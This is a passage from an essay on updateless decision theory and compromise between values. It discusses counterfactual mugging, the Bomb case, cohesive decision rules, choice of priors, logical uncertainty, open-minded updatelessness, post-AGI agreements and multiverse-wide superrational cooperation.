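Here ic(w : s) is the probability she initially gave to world w, supposing that she follows s, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to that world. She finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes in her present situation. In counterfactual mugging, the strategy of paying scores $4,950, so she pays.

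This is very close to UDT1.1, which Dai proposed in the same year. The main difference is that Dai treats a choice as the output of a program, while Meacham leaves open how a strategy bears on the world and offers a causal and an evidential version. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, mention cohesive and functional decision theory as rivals to evidential decision theory that recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

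People often ask Meacham why anyone should do what was reasonable by their initial probabilities instead of their current ones. He replies that anyone who asks this is assuming that being reasonable means maximizing expected utility by current probabilities, which is the point in dispute. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its recommendations seem right.

Meacham also gives a second version, which uses the agent's *current* utilities with her initial probabilities. The two versions differ only if her values change. Suppose she at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later cares only about money. Under the first version she should go on promoting happiness, while under the second she should follow whatever plan would have looked best for making money. Choosing between the versions means answering Ngo's question about whose utility function the earlier chooser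 should use. Only the first version binds successors to a compromise their ancestor favored, and it requires them to act on values they no longer have.

Meacham admits that his rules have odd results. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under his rules she should go, even though she expects to drink. A compromise among successors can fail in the same way if the ancestor chooses it on the assumption that everyone will comply.

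### A bomb in the free box

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict your choice. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and left it empty otherwise. Her chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behavior again.

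MacAskill thinks you should obviously take Right and pay the $100. Under functional decision theory, you should take Left despite the bomb, and the same is true of updateless decision theory on the usual reading of the case. Judged by the prior, someone disposed to take Left almost always finds it empty and loses nothing, while someone disposed to take Right almost always loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

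This breaks MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the act with the best result if you know exactly what each act will bring you. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. Critics still raise such objections, as in the post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026).

Demski replies that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem, because an agent who would take Left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of facing the bomb. On this view, objecting to the policy is like objecting to a sensible bet because you lost it. The comparison is imperfect, since a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas you can still save your life by paying $100.

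Another reply is to doubt the tiny error rate. If you really saw the bomb and the note, someone would be far more likely to have misled you about the predictor than she would be to have made such a rare mistake. Suppose your prior gave a one-in-a-million chance of finding a bomb in Left even if you were disposed to take it. Taking Left would then be the better policy only if burning to death were less bad than losing $100 million. Most people would pay the $100, and an updateless agent with their values would do the same. This makes the theory less alarming in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's case as he describes it.

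*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends functional decision theory by appealing to the link between agent and predictor. If you correctly predict that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42, your prediction and its answer both depend on the same sum. Likewise, the predictor's simulation and your choice both depend on your decision procedure. MacAskill points out that people can often predict a choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it. The defense is weaker for such predictions, as when a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two.

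MacAskill also has a less dramatic objection. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you find that you prefer hummus. Choosing by the prior seems to mean ordering avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn, and the best policy by the prior is to order whichever you turn out to prefer. Here the updateless agent behaves like an updateful one. The two disagree about Bomb because what you would do after reading the note affects whether the bomb is there.

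### Being the right sort of agent

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that being the type of agent who tends to do well is different from choosing rationally. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you can escape ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed and can't change that.

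He accepts that an engineer might do well to build an agent that refuses, because it would rarely meet blackmailers, although it would do worse than other agents whenever it did. But choosing what agent to build is different from choosing what to do as that agent. The engineer's choice also depends on the environment, since an unfair world could punish agents just for following functional decision theory.

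MacAskill similarly separates the two questions by applying causal decision theory to characters and rules as well as to acts. He can then hold that defecting is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and also that it is best to be a cooperative person, for instance because other people can tell what you are like. On this view, it can be worth becoming someone who keeps a compromise, even though breaking it would be rational when your turn comes to lose.

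Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about instead. Suppose two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares about both sentences equally never does worse by staying silent. If the other is silent too, they serve two years in total instead of ten, and if the other confesses, the total is ten years either way. Likewise, someone too proud to give in to blackmail will refuse to pay without needing an unusual decision theory.

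#### Commitment instead of rational choice

The proposal to treat updateless decision theory as a theory of commitment also relies on this separation. You would make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If you later meet Omega, you pay because you have become someone who keeps that commitment. You can even admit that paying is irrational, much as you might get up early because you told yourself to, though you no longer feel like it.

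This makes paying easier to understand, but the case for such a broad commitment is incomplete. If you judge a commitment by its effects, you have good reason to cover predictions that people will make after today, but that reason doesn't extend to a prediction Omega made last week. The updateless theory covers both, so someone who commits only for the benefits might make a narrower commitment than the theory requires.

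Meacham distinguishes two meanings of binding. The agent may have an extra option, such as signing a contract that settles what will happen, or she may have enough willpower to carry out her plans. Willpower alone doesn't help someone who always follows standard decision theory, because she can't carry out a plan that requires an act the theory forbids. Anyone who keeps the general commitment by willpower has therefore stopped choosing in the standard way.

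Some defenders of standard decision theory blame these bad results on the agent's inability to bind herself. Meacham doesn't accept this excuse. Being able to bind yourself is useful, and so is being omniscient, but a theory should still give good advice to people who lack both abilities.

### Does the theory recommend itself?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 whether an agent who used a decision rule to decide which rule to follow would choose that same rule. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending if its followers' behavior is among the strategies that the rule ranks as best.

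Causal decision theory fails this test in a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The first is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on, and each piece's utility to her equals its fraction of the apple. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units of utility. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she does better by taking each one, whatever she does about the others. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. A strategy of taking only the first hundred would have given her almost 1, and causal decision theory itself ranks that strategy above what its followers do. Evidential decision theory fails the test in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

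Meacham argues that cohesive rules do better on this test. Updateless decision theory has the same advantage, because an agent who uses it follows the strategy it ranks highest. But passing the test doesn't show that a rule is right. A rule that ranked strategies by how often they led an agent to take the box on the left, and required agents always to take that box, would also pass.

Meacham also applies the test only to agents who expect to update correctly, keep the same values and follow the rule. If you expect your values to change, following even a good rule may mean preventing your later self from following it, because that self will use it to pursue something else. The test therefore does not support the theory when later selves want different things, which is the case that matters most for value aggregation.

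### Values that refer to "me"

Dai thinks people may resist the verdict in Bomb because they have indexical values, such as wanting money or safety for themselves. An updateless utility function scores complete histories of the world. It can give different people in a history different weights, but those weights must stay the same whatever the agent observes. It therefore cannot represent a value about "me" that favors a different person depending on what I learn about who and where I am.

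Dai divides Bomb into two versions. If the simulated person saw *no* bomb in Left, what you would do on seeing one had no effect on the prediction. The updateless theory then agrees with MacAskill that you should pay the $100. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are that person or the real one. Someone who cares only about herself can reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she should take Right. The updateless theory can't accept this reasoning, because the theory requires her to give weight to what the simulated person's choice does for the real one.

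One commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but pointed out that she had made no such commitment, and he didn't know how to show that she was wrong to choose Right without one. The commenter then suggested a utility function that counts only the people who see the bomb. This function gives the selfish answer, but anyone who adopted it permanently would no longer be selfish in the ordinary way, because she would keep caring about those people whoever she turned out to be.

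Indexical values can put a person in conflict with her later selves. Suppose someone will copy you tonight, and tomorrow one copy will be able to pay $1 to give the other $1,000. Today you don't know which copy you will be, so you want the one who can pay to do it. Tomorrow that copy will want money for itself and refuse. You and that copy would both describe your values as "money for me", but "me" would refer to different people.

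If you could rewrite your values today, you would have a reason to remove this conflict. Dai therefore isn't satisfied with just telling people with indexical values to use causal decision theory. He considers what to do about such values a major open problem, and doesn't conclude that they are mistaken. He thinks the problem matters less for AI, since designers have no obvious reason to give a machine selfish values.

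For someone with indexical values, even counterfactual mugging is a conflict between two parties. After the coin lands tails, she wants money in *this* branch, and the $10,000 would go to somebody else in the heads branch.

### What would make the losing side comply?

How much someone must care about other branches depends on what the compromise achieves there. In the mugging, the prize is a hundred times the payment, so anyone who cares about the heads branch more than a hundredth as much as her own has reason to pay. In the swap between the paperclip and lollipop maximizers, the paperclip maximizer gives up 2 paperclips in world L and gains 10 in world P. Even if it doesn't care about lollipops, it has reason to comply as long as it cares about paperclips in world P more than a fifth as much as in world L, and the other agent's behavior in world P depends on the paperclip maximizer's policy.

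An agent that cares only about its own branch needs a further reason to keep to the earlier choice, such as a promise, enforcement or reputation. A person who hates breaking her word may keep an agreement with a friend even when doing so leaves her worse off in other ways. She could join a savings plan that charges a penalty for early withdrawal, so that saving remains the better choice when she is tempted to spend. These arrangements work for sophisticated choosers because they change the payoffs after the outcome, so nobody has to act against her preferences.

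But somebody has to set up such an arrangement before the parties know who will lose. Nesov's version of the mugging rules out any advance arrangement, so a person who cares only about the tails branch has no outside reason to pay. People who can only imagine a common starting point can't have made promises there either. They have to create any outside reasons to comply in the world they actually share.

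Parties with limited enforcement can still choose a smaller compromise. Suppose breaking the agreement would be as bad for the paperclip maximizer as losing slightly more than one paperclip. It won't give up all its resources in world L, because it would lose two paperclips. It will give up half of them, and if the lollipop maximizer does the same in world P, both still gain.

| Share each agent gives up where its good is hard to make | Paperclips in world L | Paperclips in world P | Average |
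|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Half | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The lollipop maximizer's averages are the same. A chooser who assumed full compliance would pick the last row and, like the alcoholic at the bar, rely on later choices that nobody was going to make. If she plans for the enforcement the parties actually have, she will pick the middle row, which gives each of them 8 instead of the 6 they would get when the larger deal failed.

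## Which prior should be used, and how much should it leave out?

Parties who would all keep an agreement still need a prior to draw it up, and different priors can lead to different agreements. In counterfactual mugging, if h is the chance of heads, paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars in expectation, which is positive only when h is greater than 1/101.

| Chance of heads | Value of paying |
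|---|---|
| 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 1/10 | $910 |
| 1/50 | $102 |
| 1/101 | $0 |
| 1/200 | −$49.50 |

Someone who started with a prior of 1/50 pays, while someone who started with 1/200 refuses. Both can be updateless, and seeing the coin land tails gives neither a reason to change.

Compromises between values depend on the prior in the same way. The ancestor who must buy a machine before she becomes either a paperclip maximizer or a lollipop maximizer counts the two goods equally. If she has a probability p of becoming the paperclip maximizer, the paperclip machine is worth 20p, the lollipop machine 20(1 − p) and the dual machine 12. She buys the dual machine only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Otherwise she buys the machine that suits her more likely successor, and the less likely one would get nothing it wants.

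### Broad priors and Lizard World

A neutral prior that everyone could accept would help. One candidate is Solomonoff's prior, which covers every world that a computer program could generate and favors worlds with shorter programs. In messages from 2007, later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai argued against treating any such prior as the objective one. The length of a program depends on the programming language, there are infinitely many languages, and nobody knows what would make one the right choice. The prior also leaves out any world that no program could generate.

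Demski's Lizard World example illustrates a further problem that a broad prior creates for an updateless agent. Suppose your prior gave equal chances to living on Earth and living among lizards who reward anyone with an updateful policy. You are on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. A policy of paying gains $4,950 on average if you are on Earth but forfeits the reward if you are in Lizard World. You should therefore refuse if the reward is worth more than $4,950, even though you can see that there are no lizards. If Lizard World had a probability of one in a million, you should still refuse if the reward were more than about $5 billion.

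Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar surroundings, so Demski thinks an updateless agent will probably fail to learn. Dai replied that an ordinary Bayesian might also believe in a God who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski accepted the comparison but thought the updateless agent was worse off, because an updateful agent at least drops Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth. Another reader suggested that worlds rewarding a policy might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel.

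### How far back, and how long to think?

Leaving more knowledge out of the prior lets an agent win more bets. Suppose Omega offers you two counterfactual muggings, one on a coin tossed yesterday and one on a coin whose result you have known for ten years. If you choose from the standpoint you had a week ago, you pay in the first and refuse in the second. To pay in both, you have to choose from the standpoint you had more than ten years ago, when you knew less about your life and perhaps wanted different things.

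Going back further also brings in more possible versions of you. Last week, there were only a few people you were likely to become, but a standpoint from before your birth includes everyone you might have grown up to be, and each of their values could get some weight in what you do now.

A reader of Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* takes this almost to its limit by imagining an agent that has just woken up with its utility function in a sealed envelope. Before opening it, the agent can commit to cooperating with every agent that ever faces the same choice. It will then refuse to steal five dollars from another such agent if the victim would lose more than that. The reader expects this commitment to raise total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility.

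This is nearly pure value aggregation, but as Ngo objected, the agent knows so little that it has no values of its own to use in setting an exchange rate between the values it is combining.

UDT2, the variant that prompted Ngo's doubts about going back to an earlier agent, has the agent decide when to stop thinking as well as what to do. Dai proposed it in January 2011 to deal with a prisoner's dilemma between two updateless programs, A and B. A can run for 10¹⁰⁰ steps before deciding, and B can run for vastly more. B is therefore likely to learn A's move by simulating A. B then treats that move as settled and defects.

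Dai's solution was for each program to rewrite itself early as a new program, K. K simulates the original A and B, and cooperates only if both turn into K within a time limit. If B discovers that A has become K, B still does best by becoming K, because otherwise A will defect. A UDT2 agent compares all the programs it could become and how long it could wait before becoming one.

No fixed amount of thinking suits every problem. In one of Dai's variants of Newcomb's problem, Omega simulates you for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and fills the closed box only if the simulation has decided by then to take that box alone. You have 10²⁰⁰ steps, but you should decide within the first 10¹⁰⁰. In another, Omega spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting which of a million boxes you will choose, and puts $1 million in every other box. Here you should use your extra 10⁵⁰ steps to become harder to predict. Dai later wrote about not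 being very happy with UDT2. An agent also has to use what it knows before thinking to judge when to stop, so a bad prior can make it stop too soon.

### Bets on mathematics

Omega could replace the coin with a digit of pi that you have never calculated, and ask for $100 if the digit is odd. You then have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know. If you think odd and even are equally likely, paying is still worth $4,950.

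You could coherently imagine the coin landing either way, and no amount of thought would have told you which to expect. The digit of pi could only ever have had one value, and a computer could have found it. One reader of Demski's essay would keep paying on coins but leaned toward never paying on digits of pi, because a universe with a different digit would be inconsistent with something else.

Ngo compared a digit of pi with the question of whether there are infinitely many primes. Suppose 2, 3 and 5 were the only primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives 31, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them, so it must have a prime factor that isn't on the list. The same happens with any finite list. To imagine a world with finitely many primes, you have to change something else about multiplication or division, and it isn't obvious where to stop. Omega would have to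 choose these changes before working out what you would have done. Ngo thought paying was less tempting if you didn't know whether you would consider Omega's choice fair.

Changing the digit would require every correct method of calculating it to give a different answer, because it follows from the definition of pi. It still looks easier to change because so little of what you know depends on it. Nesov suggested first finding all the ways in which your reasoning depends on a fact, because changing only some of them produces a broken imaginary world. This helps with the primes, but someone still has to decide what to put in the fact's place.

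The difficulty affects value aggregation because people partly work out their values by thinking. Suppose two moral theories look equally likely to you, but enough reflection would show that the first is correct. A compromise made before that reflection still gives the second theory some influence. The justification for this depends on what you would have done if the second theory had been correct, which may be no easier to define than a world with finitely many primes.

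### Updating on computations but not on observations

One proposal is to stay updateless about observations but accept the results of your own computations. Its proposer argued that such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and can still cooperate in the realistic versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. It would lose money in muggings based on mathematics, but these seem rare, and it could sometimes make up for the loss by committing itself in other ways, such as building another agent. A commenter on Demski's essay similarly favored a prior for physics and learning for logic.

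Martín Soto raised three objections, one of them philosophical. Following W. V. Quine, he doubts that there is a sharp line between facts you work out and facts you observe. The proposer replied that an agent can distinguish what it calculates internally from what reaches it through its senses. That works for a single program, but a person who reads an answer off a calculator seems to be both calculating and observing.

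Soto considers his second objection more worrying. Even if everyone drew the line in the same place, other agents might not give up the advantages of ignoring some computations. In a bargain, an agent that commits before working out what the other side will do can sometimes force the other side to give way. An agent that always takes account of its own calculations may then yield. The proposer asked for a realistic case in which ignoring mathematics would help, and was willing to lose some value for a simpler theory.

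His third objection is to making up the loss through other commitments. The agent has to choose these before it has thought much, so it may choose badly. It also can't learn everything first and then decide which of that knowledge to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent settled the matter in advance and is therefore updateless.

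Under the proposal, someone combining values would let moral reflection take full effect but still compromise between the selves that different experiences would have shaped. But people's values usually change through a mixture of experience and thought, so it would often be unclear which changes called for a compromise.

### Revising the prior

All these proposals assume that the prior includes the relevant possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of. They use a game of Chicken, in which Alice and another driver head toward each other and each can swerve or dare (keep going). The other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare regardless, and dares if she would then swerve. A "crazy" predictor dares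 whatever she does. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. Let c be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c |
| Swerve if the other driver dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She should be ready to swerve if c is above 1/10. But suppose she has never heard of crazy predictors. She plans to dare, expecting the other driver to swerve, and then sees the car coming straight at her. She realizes only now that the driver may be crazy.

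A closed-minded agent keeps to the original plan and crashes. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now recognizes, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice thinks she should have given the two types equal chances, daring is worth −5 and she swerves. If she thinks c should have been 1/20, daring is worth −0.5 and she keeps going, even though she can see the other car coming. Either way, she is still updateless, because she has corrected her prior without updating it on what the other driver did.

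A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that daring will make Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve, it will dare, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, it would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues therefore define a second version, in which an agent keeps its old plan whenever revising it would expose the agent to such exploitation. They prefer the first version. With c at 1/2, the second commits Alice to a policy worth −5 by her own corrected prior to avoid a loss of 1 to a normal predictor.

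Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its new prior after discovering a possibility it hadn't considered. A popular rule keeps the relative odds of the old possibilities the same and makes room for the new one. Critics reply that the discovery can itself be evidence about the old possibilities. Macé and colleagues also leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values. Suppose an agent planned for the possibility that it would value paperclips or lollipops, but it came to love music instead. If it were open-minded, its later self would ask how much weight the love of music should have had at the start, and would answer as someone who already loves music. An agent that expects to acquire preferences it now rejects therefore has a reason to remain closed-minded about its values.

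#### Learning which prior is right

Demski extends open-mindedness to agents that have thought of every possibility but are unsure how to weigh them. Suppose we could give a superintelligent machine the correct human utility function and wanted it to use our prior as well. We have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, and the machine will be able to tell which is ours. A plan that averaged the two could be catastrophic when judged by the correct one, so we would want the machine to learn which prior is correct and use it. Demski thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we should have. As with puppies and rainbows, an ordinary updateless agent can already learn such things unless what happens in one hypothesis's worlds matters under another.

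Demski also describes a rule called Eventual Learning, without fully endorsing it. The agent chooses using the beliefs it held at an earlier time, but that time moves forward, so the agent eventually takes every fact into account. For example, it might always use its beliefs from ten years ago. Suppose Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A standard updateless agent pays forever, while the agent with the ten-year delay stops after ten years. If it applied the same rule to a compromise between values, the losing party's share would also end after ten years.

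Bargaining between the branches could limit the payments too. In Demski's example, you have $500, Omega will come five times, and you choose the policy that maximizes the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails.

| Times you pay | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | **6,150,000** |
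| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The result that you pay twice assumes that both branches end up with nothing if there is no deal. If each branch would instead keep its $500, any payment leaves the tails branch worse off than no deal, so it has no reason to bargain. Demski acknowledges that the heads branch has nothing to offer in return.

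An agent that changes its prior may also want to stop itself from doing so, since the change looks like a mistake by its current prior. Demski replied in 2024 that no theorem showed that updateless agents never want to modify themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved such a theorem in a 2025 paper, for UDT1.1 in fair worlds. The theorem supports an agent that trusts its prior, but doesn't help someone decide which prior to trust.

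Demski's proposal also needs a standard for when a prior is correct. A tossed coin lands one way or the other, so even odds don't describe the result itself. Demski counts a coin as fair if its toss fits naturally into a sequence whose frequency of heads settles near one half, with no other pattern that a limited reasoner could exploit. It is harder to say what sequence your possible moral views would belong to. In a May 2026 summary of the approach on LessWrong, also titled *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski still described combining the advantages of updating and not updating as a goal.

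### Dai's unsolved problems

In 2023 Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. Dai listed seven difficulties that the theory had exposed, and most of them have only partial replies.

| Problem | Replies |
|---|---|
| People seem to have indexical values, which put them in conflict with their own copies | They could commit to caring about their copies, which changes the values |
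| Agents may race to commit before thinking, and it is unclear how to be updateless about logic | Update on computations only, or revise the prior |
| If beliefs about which copy you are turn out to be preferences, where do those preferences come from? | Arguments for averaging, for self-interested people |
| Causal reasoners do well among updateless ones | They may only be benefiting from belonging to a small group |
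| Game theory becomes more confusing | Partial models of bargaining |
| People can't inspect their own source code | They can still notice that others reason as they do, for instance about voting |
| Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "if this computation had come out differently" | No agreed definition |

The fourth problem arises when most of a population is updateless, a few members reason causally, and nobody can tell who is who. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If 90% of the population is updateless, those agents average 1.8 by cooperating, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. The causal reasoners defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so they don't want to become updateless. A reader argued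 that any small group that looked after only itself would do equally well. Dai replied that a lone updateless agent among causal reasoners gains no such advantage, so the choice of decision theory still seems to matter.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected to calling the problems wide open. Kosoy was developing a theory in which agents first demand their best outcome and gradually lower their demands until some group can secure what it wants. Kosoy first said the results would be Pareto optimal, but then corrected this to say that two agents that are different enough may both defect, and that larger groups can fail even if their members are identical. Dai still considered most of the problems wide open. Dai's later list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes decision theory and the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty.

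Kosoy and Dai also disagreed about the prior. Kosoy thinks the prior is subjective and no prior is best everywhere, because agents with a given prior do well in the worlds it favors. Dai would find an arbitrary choice unsatisfying and thinks it is an open philosophical question what our priors should contain. If Kosoy is right, people who start from different priors may never agree on a fair compromise, even if they are all updateless.

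### When to make an agreement

People who can't settle on an ideal prior may still have to decide whether to make a deal now or learn more first. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers this choice for deals made before an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI. Some of these deals are possible only while the parties don't know who will benefit.

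In its main example, the United States and China expect that one of them will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Each cares about the order of magnitude of its share, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of that share. At even odds, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to give up the gamble.

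| Chance that the US wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

If news moved the odds from 50% to either 10% or 90%, the surplus would fall by more than a third. Forethought proves that under these assumptions, waiting never increases the expected surplus, whatever the starting odds. The side that is ahead may want to wait for better terms, but the other can offer it enough to settle now. The result depends on both sides disliking risk. If each side valued resources in proportion to their amount, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each at even odds, and no division of 10,000 units could give both that much.

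People could make similar deals about moral questions. Suppose Ava and Ben each have 50 units, and a certain moral view has a 10% chance of proving correct. Ava thinks each unit will do 100 times as much good if it does. Ben values resources equally either way. He promises her all 50 of his units if the view is correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it isn't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, while Ava's expected impact rises from 545 to about 1,040. Once reflection settles the question, one of them has nothing to gain from the trade.

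The case for waiting is that people may otherwise give away things they don't yet understand, or act on moral mistakes they would later have corrected. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth, and most people quickly sold them for very little. Unlike someone who loses a fair bet, these sellers had reason to regret the decision itself and not just its result.

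Forethought favors early deals when the gains depend on shared uncertainty and the deals would leave power less concentrated or give moral motives more influence. It is most enthusiastic about power-sharing deals between major states, though it considers these the hardest to enforce. It regards private deals over resources people already own as relatively safe, and deals that commit large shares of future income or political influence as riskier. The reasons to wait are strongest when the parties haven't reflected enough to understand the stakes and couldn't recover from a mistake. Forethought would therefore allow the most promising deals gradually, with safeguards such as a test of understanding or a cap of perhaps 10% on the share of future resources anyone can stake.

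States could also agree to renegotiate after a fixed period, as the Antarctic Treaty allowed after 30 years. But a side that had pulled ahead by then would demand better terms, and both might race to gain that advantage.

Another safeguard is to let an arbitrator cancel a deal if one party misjudged it given what was knowable at the time, but not merely because that party lost. Macé and colleagues similarly let Alice correct her prior to the one she should have had, without updating on the other driver's move. The arbitrator would have to be careful, because the party asking to cancel would usually be the one that lost.

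## Does the method work between agents that never shared a past?

The argument for combining values is strongest for agents with a common ancestor, because she gives them a single prior, a set of weights for their values and a plan that she may actually have made. Strangers start with none of these, and if they live too far apart to communicate, they can't sign a contract either. Any substitute for a common origin has to come from something they already share.

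### Similar minds in a large universe

Caspar Oesterheld gives the most ambitious answer in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He thinks a similar way of reasoning can be enough even without a shared past. He starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 writing on such problems. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply C or D without talking to one another. Replying C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. If everyone replies C, they get $38 each, and if everyone replies D, they get $5 each. But whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by replying D.

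The letter adds that all the players think alike about strange problems like this one. If so, your decision to reply C is a sign that the others will too. Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality. The link between the players' choices doesn't have to be perfect. If replying C raises each other player's chance of replying C by d, you gain 19 × $2 × d on average and give up $5, so C is better whenever d is above about 0.13.

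Oesterheld extends this to agents who will never meet:

1. The universe, or a collection of universes, is probably so large that it contains a vast number of intelligent beings whom we can't observe or affect.
2. Some of them reason about such problems as we do, so our decisions are evidence about theirs.
3. They want different things, but some of them care about what happens in our part of the universe, and some of us care about theirs.
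4. Each of us sometimes has a chance to do a lot for someone else's values at little cost to our own.
5. If we take these chances, distant agents who reason like us probably do so too, and our values gain more there than they lose here.

In his example, a woman cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little remains. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 by her values, or help build a happy and inventive society, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, an art lover lives among endless interesting things and a lot of suffering that would be easy to relieve. Both do better by their own values if each serves the other's.

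Suppose there are a billion agents of each kind, and her decision to help makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to help. About 10 million more art lovers then relieve suffering, which is worth 1 billion to her, and 10 million more agents like her give up 1 each. The gain is about 100 times the loss, so she should keep reducing suffering if her choice is less than a hundredth as strongly correlated with the art lovers' choices as with those of her own kind. A larger population doesn't change this, because it multiplies the gain and the loss equally. Oesterheld doubts that the difference in correlation is that large, because agents with almost any values can make decisions in the same way.

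Learning about the other players can also stop your choice from being evidence about theirs. In another of his examples, a postal worker who is hardly ever wrong tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will reply D. Your own reply is now almost no evidence about theirs, so you may as well take the $5. If the postal worker says much the same to every player, nearly all of them will reply D. If they had all settled on C beforehand and ignored him, they would have got $38 each. Oesterheld therefore recommends that superrational agents be updateless too.

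### A compromise between strangers

Hofstadter's players all have the same two options, but distant agents have different powers and opportunities. Oesterheld recommends that they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, each in its own part of the universe. He relies on a version of Harsanyi's theorem, which doesn't determine the weights, but he argues against giving your own values extra weight. For example, two agents might each have a choice between taking some amount for themselves and giving the other slightly more. If both favor themselves and take, each ends up with less than if both had given.

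He also rejects scoring outcomes from 0 to 1 for each party and adding up the scores. A millionaire who made this deal with a beggar would spend half her fortune on his wishes and get very little back, so she would have no reason to agree. He prefers weights that give every party the same expected gain from the compromise. He admits that this condition is incomplete, because it doesn't specify what to measure the gain against or how to compare gains between parties.

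The weights also depend on what the parties know when they choose them. Suppose two agents who reason alike will each control a distant cake machine tomorrow. One values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can send either one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other agent. Both machines will make the same flavor, and today the two flavors look equally likely.

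| What they do | Strawberry lover, if vanilla | Vanilla lover, if vanilla | Average for each over both flavors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to herself | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavor | 0 | 4.4 | **2.2** |

Today both prefer the last row. If the flavor turns out to be vanilla, the strawberry lover gets nothing from that plan and would rather have the second row. Oesterheld concludes that they should choose the weights from the earlier viewpoint and keep to them. This resembles the swap between the lollipop and paperclip maximizers, except that neither agent has promised the other anything. Each works out the plan alone and relies on the other to reason the same way.

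Many agents can't take part. Oesterheld excludes those who care only about their own acts, feelings or surroundings. Cooperators must also be able to work out what others want and have some power to provide it, and the exchange must leave everyone better off. He imagines aliens called Namuhs who understand the argument but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs can't exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do could help them.

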